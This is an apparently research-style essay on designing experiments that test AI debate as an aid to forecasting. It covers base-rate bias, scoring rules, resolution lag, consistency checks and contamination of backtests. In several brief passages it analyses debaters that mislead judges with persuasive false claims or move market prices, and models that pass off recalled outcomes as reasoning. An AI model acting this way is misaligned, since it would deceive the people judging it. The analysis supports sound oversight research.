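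To go from 10% to 30%, the judge has to treat the transcript as nearly four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The existence of a case for YES can't justify that, since the experimenter assigned a debater to make one either way. The judge should move up only if the case is stronger than the one an advocate could usually make for such an unlikely event.

An experimenter can check for false balance before any question resolves. Well-calibrated judges raise their forecasts on some questions and lower them on others, and over many debates the changes should roughly cancel. If the average forecast is 10% before the debates and 30% after, one of the two sets is badly wrong, but the experimenter can't tell which until the questions resolve.

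Pratt and colleagues tested something close to this, without an opponent or a separate judge. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model trained on data up to July 2022, to forecast 78 questions from the Google market. A plain prompt scored 0.122. A "Both Sides" prompt, which told the model to consider factors for and against each event, scored worse, at 0.155. On events that didn't happen, the score worsened from 0.050 to 0.091, as you'd expect from false balance. On events that did happen, it stayed at 0.341, even though a simple pull towards 50% should have improved it.

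The other elaborate prompts also scored worse than the plain one, and just asking for a rationale before the answer raised the model's forecasts. The worse scores may therefore come from arguing at length rather than from considering both sides. These results come from one old model and 78 questions, so they are little more than a reason to test for false balance in debates.

Human traders can correct a bad starting point when they have a reason to. Over 90% of the Manifold questions opened at the default price of 50%, and on questions about outside events, traders moved prices down towards the base rate within a day. They didn't make this correction when users asked about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday. Those questions ended at an average price of 49.4%, and 45.0% resolved YES. Chen and colleagues suggest that traders who know little about a person have only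 the stated goal to judge by. A debate judge with no obvious comparison class could make the same mistake, especially if the YES debater describes a detailed plan.

A pull towards 50% can improve a judge's forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave Kalshi events less than a 10% chance, 19% of them happened, and when it gave them more than 90%, only 70% happened. Moving those forecasts towards 50% would have improved the score even if every argument in the debate was worthless.

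### Balancing YES and NO after the fact

Discarding NO questions at random after they resolve, until the outcomes are even, selects questions by their outcome and can reward debate for moving the judge away from the correct probability. Suppose 100 questions each have a 20% chance of YES. About 20 resolve YES and 80 resolve NO, so the experimenter discards 60 and keeps 40. On those 40, the correct forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.34, while a forecast of 50% gets 0.25, and lower is better. If debate moved the judge from 20% to 50%, the experimenter would record an improvement of 0.09, even though the judge's expected score across all the questions got worse by 0.09.

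In 2024, Pratt and colleagues proposed a weighted Brier score that keeps all the questions but has the same flaw. It is the mean of two averages, one for questions that resolve YES and one for questions that resolve NO. Suppose a fifth of all the questions resolve YES, and debate moves the judge from 10% to 30% on a question with a 10% chance of resolving YES. That question's expected ordinary Brier score worsens by 0.04, but its expected contribution to the weighted score improves by 0.035.

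Pratt and colleagues introduced the weighted score because the model with the plain prompt had beaten Google's human traders on the unweighted score, 0.122 to 0.133 (lower is better). On the weighted score, the traders won, 0.175 to 0.196. This reversal shows that the model's lead depended on the many NO outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the traders were better forecasters, because the weighted score favours anyone who gives higher probabilities. The two halves of the weighted score are worth reporting separately as a diagnostic, but an experimenter shouldn't use their average to choose a protocol.

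### Swapping YES and NO in the wording

Before the debates, an experimenter can pick half the questions at random and reverse them, so that "Will the bill pass by December?" becomes "Will the bill fail to pass by December?" About half the questions will then resolve YES whatever happens, and the experimenter won't have selected any questions by their outcomes.

Pratt and colleagues found a bias in PaLM 2 by reversing the questions. With the original wording, the model gave events an average probability of 25%. When they asked about the opposite outcomes and subtracted the answers from one, the average was 40%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.122 to 0.181. The model gave low probabilities to whatever the question described, which helped its score on the original wording because most of the questions resolved NO.

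Reversing questions stops a judge from scoring well by habitually saying NO. It doesn't remove the advantage of betting on the status quo, because a judge who reads the reversed question can still see that a bill will probably fail. It also doesn't change the score of a judge who understands both versions, since forecasts of 10% on one and 90% on the other earn the same Brier score. Each judge should see only one version, and the wording has to be natural enough that an extra negative doesn't cause mistakes.

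### Telling the judge the base rate

If the judge knows the base rate from the start, the debaters can't earn credit for supplying it. The experimenter has to choose which base rate to give, and the choice matters. A forecaster who gave each topic in Nel's sample its own base rate would have scored about 0.224, against 0.24 for a single constant and 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5. The constants have an unfair advantage in this comparison because they come from the same questions they are scored on. A fair baseline uses only older questions. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, a forum post, describes one such baseline, which uses questions in the same category as the new question and information available when the new question was published.

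Old base rates can mislead a judge. Historically, 30% of Metaculus questions resolved YES, but during the months when 54% did, a judge who always said 30% would have scored about 0.306, worse than one who always said 50%.

Asking a model to find its own base rate is less reliable still. Pratt and colleagues prompted PaLM 2 to begin with how often similar events had happened. This prompt scored 0.156, worse than the plain prompt, and did particularly badly on events that later happened. Even an accurate correction has limits if the forecaster can't tell which events are more likely. Chen and colleagues used earlier markets to adjust the prices of Manifold's personal-goal questions, which improved the forecasts by only 1.5%.

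### Choosing questions priced near 50%

An experimenter can choose questions whose market prices are between, say, 40% and 60% on the day of the debate. This selection is legitimate because it happens before the outcome. If the prices are accurate, about half the questions resolve YES, a constant forecast at the base rate gets a Brier score of about 0.25, and a judge who drifts towards 50% does little damage.

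The price has to reflect real trading. A new Manifold question may be at 50% only because nobody has traded on it yet, so the experimenter should wait at least a day and require a minimum number of traders. Questions near 50% are also in short supply, since many prices have moved well away from it by the end. Only 17% of Manifold's questions about outside events had final prices between 20% and 80%.

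This choice also hides false balance. A protocol that performs well on evenly matched questions might still persuade judges to take a 5% risk far too seriously, and people may want to use debate for such risks. A better design includes some questions priced near 50% and some priced near 10% or 90%, and reports the two groups separately.

### Reporting lift over the judge's own prior

Judge lift compares two forecasts of the same event, so a judge who already knows the base rate gets no credit for it. But a judge who starts at 50% on Polymarket questions and learns from the debate only that most of them resolve NO can gain 0.054. Most protocols could not add that much through real insight. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, puts the gain available over a well-calibrated market price at about 0.01 to 0.03.

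The experimenter should give the judge the base rate, record the judge's forecast, and then start the debate. To check that any improvement in scores comes from the arguments, the experimenter can move all the judges' first forecasts towards 50% by the average amount that the debates moved them. If these adjusted forecasts score as well as the judges' forecasts after the debates, the debates have corrected overconfidence but haven't helped judges tell likely events from unlikely ones.

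An experimenter would do best to keep the ordinary Brier score as the main measure, tell the judge the base rate before asking for a first forecast, and reverse the wording of a random half of the questions. None of these steps depends on knowing the outcome.

### Why the status-quo debater wins

Base rates also distort the debaters' records. If an event has a 10% chance, a perfect judge ends near 10% and the NO debater wins, even if the YES debater argued well and moved the judge up from 5% with sound evidence.

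In betting markets, a trader can win most bets and still lose money. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) tests a rule of buying NO on unlikely weather outcomes one to two days ahead. The rule won 97.8% of 11,924 trades but lost $276 after fees, because each NO share cost nearly a dollar and the rare losses outweighed the small gains. In Protos' example, a trader who pays 75 cents for NO on a typical Polymarket question wins 73.3% of the time and loses an average of 1.7 cents per share.

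The imbalance toward NO can also produce what looks like the advantage for correct answers that Khan and colleagues found. On Polymarket questions, a judge who always chose NO without reading the debate would pick the debater with the correct answer in 73% of debates.

To compare two debaters fairly, the experimenter has to run each question twice, swapping the sides and using a new judge for the second run. Suppose debater A beats debater B in 90% of debates when A argues NO and 30% when A argues YES. A looks dominant from the first figure alone, but over both sides A wins 60% and B wins 40%, a much smaller difference in skill.

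On very one-sided questions, NO may win both times when debaters A and B swap sides, leaving them tied on wins. The judge's probabilities can still show which debater was more persuasive. If judges end at a 20% probability of YES when A argues YES and at 12% when B does, A is more persuasive on that side by eight percentage points.

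## Resolution lag and ways to shorten the wait

Resolution lag is the time between a debate's verdict and the resolution of its question. A debate takes about an hour, and repeating it with the debaters' sides swapped takes about another hour, but the question can take years to resolve. This lag limits which protocols an experimenter can try, which models the results describe, and which questions the debates are about.

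### What the wait costs

An experimenter testing whether four debate rounds work better than two has to wait for a full set of outcomes before changing anything. FutureSearch calls a live forecasting ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". Its forecasting agent led 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, but the company developed it mostly on questions that had already resolved. This avoids the wait, but it works only if the models don't know the outcomes.

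Models also go out of date before their scores arrive. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a capabilities index, a composite measure of language model performance. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. An experimenter who runs debates with the leading model on questions that resolve in three months will usually get scores for a model that no longer leads.

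Those scores are still useful because they measure the model that produced the stored transcripts. If debates between two copies of a March model improved judges' forecasts, that finding still holds for the March model in December, but it may not hold for its successor. Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate over consultancy with human debaters but not with GPT-4, so a protocol's advantage can depend on who is debating.

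Waiting also leads experimenters to favour questions that resolve soon, most of which come from the news. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve NO, because such institutions move slowly. A debate on one of these questions is mainly about whether officials will meet a deadline, so experimenters may learn little from it about how debate performs on questions decades ahead.

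The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how long scoring can take when organisers choose long-range questions instead. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity, with rewards for persuasive argument as well as accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, nearly three years later. If each event had a 60% chance of happening, a debate experiment with 38 questions could reliably detect an improvement in judges' forecasts only if their initial forecasts were off by about 45 percentage points.

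### A worked schedule

Suppose an experimenter runs three streams of debates, each with 25 new questions a week. Questions resolve after two weeks in the first stream, 13 weeks in the second, and a year in the third. A useful sample is 750 questions if judges start ten points away from a true chance of 60%, and 190 if they start 20 points away. Each stream reaches 750 debates with its thirtieth weekly batch, and the scores for that batch arrive two weeks, 13 weeks or a year later, depending on the stream.

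| Resolution lag | First scores | 190 questions scored | 750 questions scored | Debates still unscored in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Week 3 | Week 10 | Week 32 | 50 |
| Three months | Week 14 | Week 21 | Week 43 | 325 |
| One year | Week 53 | Week 60 | Week 82 | 750 |

Holding 50 debates a week instead of 25 would bring the 750th score forward by 15 weeks in every stream. This would roughly halve the total time for two-week questions, but the one-year stream would still take until week 67.

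In two years, an experimenter who waits for 750 scores before each redesign could test three versions of a protocol with two-week questions, two with three-month questions, or one with one-year questions. Running several versions at once on the same questions would be better, though it would require more judges. The experimenter should also use one model throughout, even though the top model on Epoch's index would change about four times in 30 weeks at the median pace.

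The schedule assumes that every question resolves at its deadline, but many don't. "Will the bill pass by 31 December?" resolves YES on the day the bill passes, and NO only at the end of the year. Suppose 100 such questions each have a 20% chance of YES, with that chance spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about ten have resolved YES and none have resolved NO. A debate protocol that pushed every judge towards YES would therefore score very well in July, but very badly in January, when about 80 of the questions have resolved NO. The experimenter should score a batch only once all its deadlines have passed.

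Old batches can have the same problem. According to *The copier line*, the 57 resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' ForecastBench score come from a batch of 90. The other 33 hadn't resolved after two years and are unlikely to be a random sample of the batch.

### Where the questions come from

At 25 questions a week, each stream would use 1,300 a year. Human question writers would struggle to supply that many. The Metaculus tournament described in *FutureEval spring results* had 327 questions, of which only 56% were yes-or-no, and the organisers annulled 30 of them. Each question was open for 90 minutes, which suits bots better than people who have to read a debate.

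Automatic question writing makes supply much less of a problem. Bosse and colleagues' system at FutureSearch works like this:

1. Collect 2,500 pieces of text as starting points. The researchers used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.
2. Have an AI agent search the web and propose one to seven rough questions from each text. This gave 14,073 questions.
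3. Have another agent add precise resolution criteria.
4. Have further agents grade each question on its quality, its clarity, and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three go forward.
5. Remove duplicates.

About one in nine questions remained, 1,499 in total. The web search in step 2 matters because models working from memory proposed questions about events that organisers had already postponed, and named resolution sources that did not exist.

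Bosse and colleagues generated the questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, to resolve between 15 October and 31 December. In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each outcome. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.5. As a check, an expert forecaster resolved 100 random questions by hand, annulled three of them, and found four errors in the automatic resolutions. From these counts, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that about 95% of the resolutions were correct. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, twice the rate estimated here, but with a sample of only 100, the system's true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions considered 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another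 17% trivial or uninteresting.

The resolver struggles most to establish that something obscure didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because finding no search results doesn't show that the Treasury added no names. Errors of this kind would favour the NO debater, although the two wrong yes-or-no resolutions in the checked sample went in opposite directions. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set.

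The forecasts show that the questions reward better forecasting. A constant forecast at the base rate (29% resolved YES) would have scored 0.207.

| Forecaster | Brier score | 95% interval | Improvement on the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123–0.146 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141–0.157 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146–0.163 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155–0.176 | 20% |
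| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168–0.191 | 13% |

All five models overestimated the chance of YES on average, with mean forecasts between 37% and 42%. Subtracting the excess from every forecast would improve the Brier score by 0.006 to 0.016. If these models were the judges, a debate that only lowered their forecasts could therefore produce a respectable improvement in the score.

Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, too late to research the questions in October with the other models. Bosse and colleagues had stored GPT-5's research, so they gave it to Gemini and told the model the date was still October. Researchers running debates could store evidence the same way and let later models argue from it, as long as those models haven't learned the outcomes.

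According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, generating hard questions costs far less than forecasting them at an expert level. The bottleneck in a debate experiment is therefore the judges' time. If each session takes half an hour, human judges need 375 hours to give 750 verdicts, and another 375 hours for a consultancy comparison. With enough judges, an experimenter could hold all 750 debates in two weeks and have the scores about three months later, instead of in week 43. But the outcomes would then all depend on the same few months of news.

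### ForecastBench's rolling rounds

ForecastBench avoids a single long wait by running a new round every two weeks. Each night, a program adds questions to a bank and looks up new outcomes. The current rounds are half the original size, with 250 questions from forecasting platforms and markets and 250 generated from datasets (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

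For each dataset question, Karger and colleagues ask for separate forecasts for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. Similarly, a judge who reads one debate about protests in Niger could give a probability for next week, next month and next year, so the same transcript would produce a score within days and more later. All the scores from one transcript would belong in the same cluster.

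New entries first appear on a preliminary leaderboard, once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved. This usually takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They join the main leaderboard, which includes market questions, after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that they needed about that long to estimate performance reliably. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on the main leaderboard on 20 October. The median stay at the top of Epoch's index is also almost exactly 50 days, so a typical leader would lose its place at about the time its score appeared on the main leaderboard.

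The questions that can be scored quickly are the least suited to debate. For example, forecasting whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next month mostly requires looking up past figures. In July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but only two ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. An experimenter who used only the ten-day scores would learn how debate affects the reading of statistics, but little about how it affects that kind of judgment.

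ForecastBench now reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values.

### Consistency checks

Some scores don't depend on outcomes at all. If one judge gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and another gives it a 60% chance of failing, at least one of them is wrong, and the experimenter knows this before the vote. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automatic test:

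1. Take a forecasting question, or two related ones.
2. Have a language model write logically connected questions, such as the opposite of the original or a question about both events happening.
3. Have a model check that the new questions have the intended connection.
4. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
5. Measure how far the answers break the rules of probability.

The negation check, one of ten checks, requires the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. The conditional check requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. For example, a judge who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing the House, and a 50% chance of passing the Senate if it passes the House, should give it a 40% chance of passing both.

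To compare violations of different rules, the researchers calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *r*, the guaranteed profit is

profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*))

The profit is zero when *p* and *r* add up to one. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions taken from forecasting platforms.

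The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions that resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation in this table means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check (arbitrage measure) | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
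| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of ten results, so luck probably explains part of it. The platform figures also come from only about 14 forecasters, many of them versions of the same models. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Better models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions, not much weaker than the correlations for the combined consistency measure.

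Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

They also released 3,000 sets of linked questions, built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. An experimenter could hold debates on some of these now, with a different judge for each linked question, and measure each protocol's consistency within a week. The outcomes would later show whether the more consistent protocol was also more accurate.

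A persuasive but wrong debater can easily pass these checks. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and the YES debater convinces every judge that party leaders have already secured the votes. Judges asked whether the bill will pass end at 70%, and those asked whether it will fail end at 30%. The forecasts are consistent, but each is off by 50 points. A false claim can also improve consistency, because all the judges then believe the same story. FutureSearch, which measures consistency by how far a reviewing model has to move a set of forecasts to reconcile them, calls this case "consistent-but-wrong". Debaters who leave every judge at 50% also pass the negation check, and the log score gave two copies of the same model an incentive to do this.

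Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. Suppose judges end at 70% when asked whether a bill will pass, and at 60% when asked whether it will fail. The wording or the debaters' roles are then affecting the verdict, and the experimenter can fix the protocol that week.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wanted quick feedback on questions that take decades to resolve. Under their method, reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as both teams have finished, so forecasters could get feedback on a 25-year forecast within days. The researchers propose "shadowing" every slow question with a reciprocal one, and also scoring the forecasts against the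 outcome once it is known.

The method relies on each team expecting the other to work hard and report honestly. If they do, a team's best guess about the other's forecast is its own best guess about the event. But the teams could also agree on a number in advance, or all say 50% to save effort, so the organisers have to design rules that make these strategies impractical. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call methods like this a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes.

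In a debate experiment, two panels of judges could read separate debates on the same question, and each judge could be scored on how well they predict the other panel's median forecast. Suppose the event has a 20% chance, but the YES debaters have a misleading argument that convinces most people that the chance is 60%. A judge who spots the flaw believes 20% but expects the other panel's median to be 60%. Reporting 20% would give a squared error of 0.16 and reporting 60% would give zero, so the scoring rewards the judge for repeating a mistake they have noticed. A debater could also say "most readers find this argument decisive", which would give judges a good reason to move their forecasts towards that debater's side even if the argument is bad.

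Having the target panel do its own research without reading any debate would be safer. Debaters could then mislead only the judges being scored, who would lose points for it. However, a debate that uncovered something the panel had missed would also lose points.

### Intermediate price moves

A market price from a week or two after the debate includes some new information, and the experimenter can use it without waiting for the outcome. *The copier line* compares two prices for 3,175 ForecastBench market questions that have since resolved. The price when the question set was built had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price ten days later scored 0.0767. If both prices were accurate given what traders knew, the difference of 0.0076 equals the average squared price change, so the typical (root-mean-square) change was about nine percentage points.

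To test whether a verdict anticipated these moves, an experimenter can calculate

(verdict − price at the debate) × (later price − price at the debate)

and average it over many questions. The average is positive if prices tend to move towards the verdicts. This measure contains much less noise than the same calculation with the outcome in place of the later price, but it also misses any insight that traders haven't yet discovered.

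Suppose a debate moves the judge's forecast from the market price to the true probability. With ForecastBench's figures, scoring against the later price requires fewer questions than scoring against the outcome only if the price moves at least 30% of the way to the judge's forecast within ten days. If it moves half the way, the later price requires about a third as many questions. If it moves a tenth of the way, the later price requires about nine times as many, and it is better to wait for the outcome. Using the later price as the target for an ordinary Brier score is riskier still, because the judge then appears to improve only if the price moves more than half the way.

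Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Prices that extreme rarely move much, so an experimenter should choose questions with less extreme prices.

A persuasive but wrong debater could argue about how traders will behave instead of whether the event will happen. For example, "The first poll will look good for this candidate, and traders always overreact to polls" is a good reason to expect a higher price next week, even though it is a poor reason to expect the candidate to win. A debater that could trade might also move the price itself. On Polymarket, if the best offers are at 34 and 40 cents, one small offer to buy at 39 cents would raise the displayed price from 37% to 39.5%. The experimenter should keep debaters off the market, keep transcripts private until the later price is recorded, and use an average of actual trades over several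 days.

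## Contamination: when a debater or judge already knows the outcome

An experimenter can avoid waiting for outcomes by running a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved but treats their outcomes as unknown. If the debates were about last year's elections, for example, they could be scored as soon as the judges gave their verdicts. The experimenter could change the number of rounds and see the effect the same day.

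A backtest fails when a debater or judge already knows the outcome. Contamination is any way they learn it, or a trace of it, before answering. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al.) describes the main ways this happens but does not prove that contamination inflated any published result. Other researchers have since measured how large the effect can be.

### Outcomes in the training data

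A model may remember events from before its training cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on questions that resolved before all of their cutoffs and 0.24 on questions that resolved after all of them. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the later questions weren't much harder.

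The researchers tracked two models by quarter, and each did worse on questions past its own training cutoff. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024. The two models scored about the same on questions that neither could have seen.

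Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly solves the problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues instructed models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, the gap between scores on earlier and later questions shrank by 48%. It shrank by 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers elections and wars so heavily. The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step. Models trained specifically to reason made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning, yet they had a larger score gap than other models (0.097 against 0.067).

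An experimenter can't rule out contamination by reading the debate transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, explaining that such ceasefires rarely come within a year. The researchers suggest that the model was probably recalling the outcome and presenting it as reasoning, but the forecast would also have been sensible without knowing the outcome, and the text doesn't show whether the model remembered it.

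The Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong found no such jump. Their Claude models did slightly better on questions that resolved after June 2025 than on those that resolved before 2025, by 0.010 to 0.031. The dividing line is poor because three of the four Claude models have later cutoffs. But the two Qwen models also did better on the later questions, by similar amounts (0.021 and 0.030), and the researchers count all the questions as later than Qwen's cutoff. The later questions were probably just easier, and memory gave the Claude models little measurable help on the earlier ones.

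The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. Metaculus tournament questions are often about treaties and ceasefires, which newspapers cover for months. Over a third of the later Polymarket questions are about crypto, sports or weather, and a model is unlikely to remember the temperature in one city on one day. Li, Li and Cong also found that heavily traded questions were slightly easier than obscure ones for the Claude models before 2025, and harder after June 2025. That fits the idea that models remember mostly prominent events. However, Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern, and the researchers say it had not seen any of the outcomes.

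Questions about events before and after the cutoff may also test different abilities. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models fell short on earlier scientific events mainly because they lacked knowledge, and on later ones mainly because they forecast poorly even with the relevant background. When GPT-5.4 predicted timing, its forecasting gap was 0.44 and its knowledge gap was 0.07. A debate about events before the cutoff could therefore mostly test recall.

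Published cutoffs are unreliable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They note that this answer could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Developers can also add recent facts after the main training. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which took place two months after the model's cutoff.

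Some developers publish no cutoff. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked the Qwen3 models for theirs and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. A model may not have a single cutoff date, since *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies by topic.

### Search results from after the question opened

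A debater that can search the web may find an outcome that its training data doesn't contain. Experimenters usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected around 100 pages per question, asking the search engine only for pages from before the question opened.

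For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. For 41% and 55%, a page gave the answer outright. The later information got through in four ways:

- Someone had updated an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar linked to newer stories. An article from 2016 carried a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
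- The page gave the wrong date. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- An omission gave the answer away. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so there couldn't have been one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most (lower is better). The pages without leaks hardly helped, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks. The effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller, because the researchers picked questions with a direct leak. The same model also labelled the leaks, so it may have misread some pages the same way in both tasks.

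Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found less cause for concern. Models did about equally well on 130 questions with news gathered on the day each question opened and on 334 questions with news gathered afterwards. The models saw only short article summaries, which may have left out sidebars and later additions. But the two sets contained different questions, and a difference of 0.03 could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

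Even after the experimenter deletes every page with later information, the search engine's ranking of the remaining pages can hint at what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned pages about American politics. In a debate set in 2018 about the risk of a pandemic, a ranking like this would give one debater a suspiciously relevant source.

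### Clues in the question, and copied forecasts

Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 who knows the answer asks you whether people will discover alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040. The same reasoning applies to a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can rule out yes. The NO debater could win by pointing this out, without discussing the Queen's health.

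These clues occur in published datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of these had resolved early, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

Questions that a program writes from old news articles leak their answers in a different way, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions like these, without giving it any news. Its accuracy reached up to 80% on four-choice questions, where guessing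 gets 25%. It got only 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, where guessing gets 50%.

Chandak and colleagues told their question-writing model not to reveal the answer, but over 40% of the questions they selected from its output still gave away something about it. They had a second model rewrite the phrases that did so, then discarded any question that still contained the answer.

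A debater or judge can also copy other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether an AI would win a bronze medal or better at the International Math Olympiad before 2026. Many traders had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model could have read those forecasts during training or found them by searching. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest that blocked prediction-market sites in its online search. Writing new questions helps too, but 21 of that benchmark's 254 agent-written questions covered the same event as a Polymarket contract.

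Blocking prediction market sites doesn't remove odds that newspapers quote. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, so the experimenter can show everyone the past market price. In a debate, the judge would see that price before giving the first forecast, so the debaters would gain nothing by quoting it.

### Which participant knows the outcome

In an ordinary forecasting test, contamination almost always makes the forecaster look better. In a debate, the effect depends on who is contaminated.

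| Who knows the outcome | Judge before the debate | Judge lift | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | Very accurate | Close to zero, or negative | Mostly the judge's memory |
| Only the debaters | Uncertain | Can be very large | Whether the judge can get a known answer out of the debaters |
| One debater | Uncertain | Depends on that debater's side | The advantage of knowing the outcome |
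| Everyone | Very accurate | Close to zero, or negative | Nothing about forecasting |

**Only the judge knows.** If a judge starts at 95% for the outcome that occurred, their Brier score is already 0.0025, so even a perfect debate can improve it by at most 0.0025. An experimenter would conclude that the protocol works very well if they looked only at final scores, and that debate is useless if they looked at judge lift. If the judge remembers only some outcomes, the questions about those events are mostly wasted. When a judge knows 30% of the outcomes and the debates don't move them on those questions, an experiment that would otherwise need 750 questions needs about 1,070.

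The lift could also be negative. Li, Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models less accurate on events from before their cutoffs and more accurate on later events. They suggest that a model asked for an immediate answer retrieves the outcome from memory, and that reasoning interferes with recall. A debate gives the judge a lot to reason about, so it could also interfere with the judge's recall.

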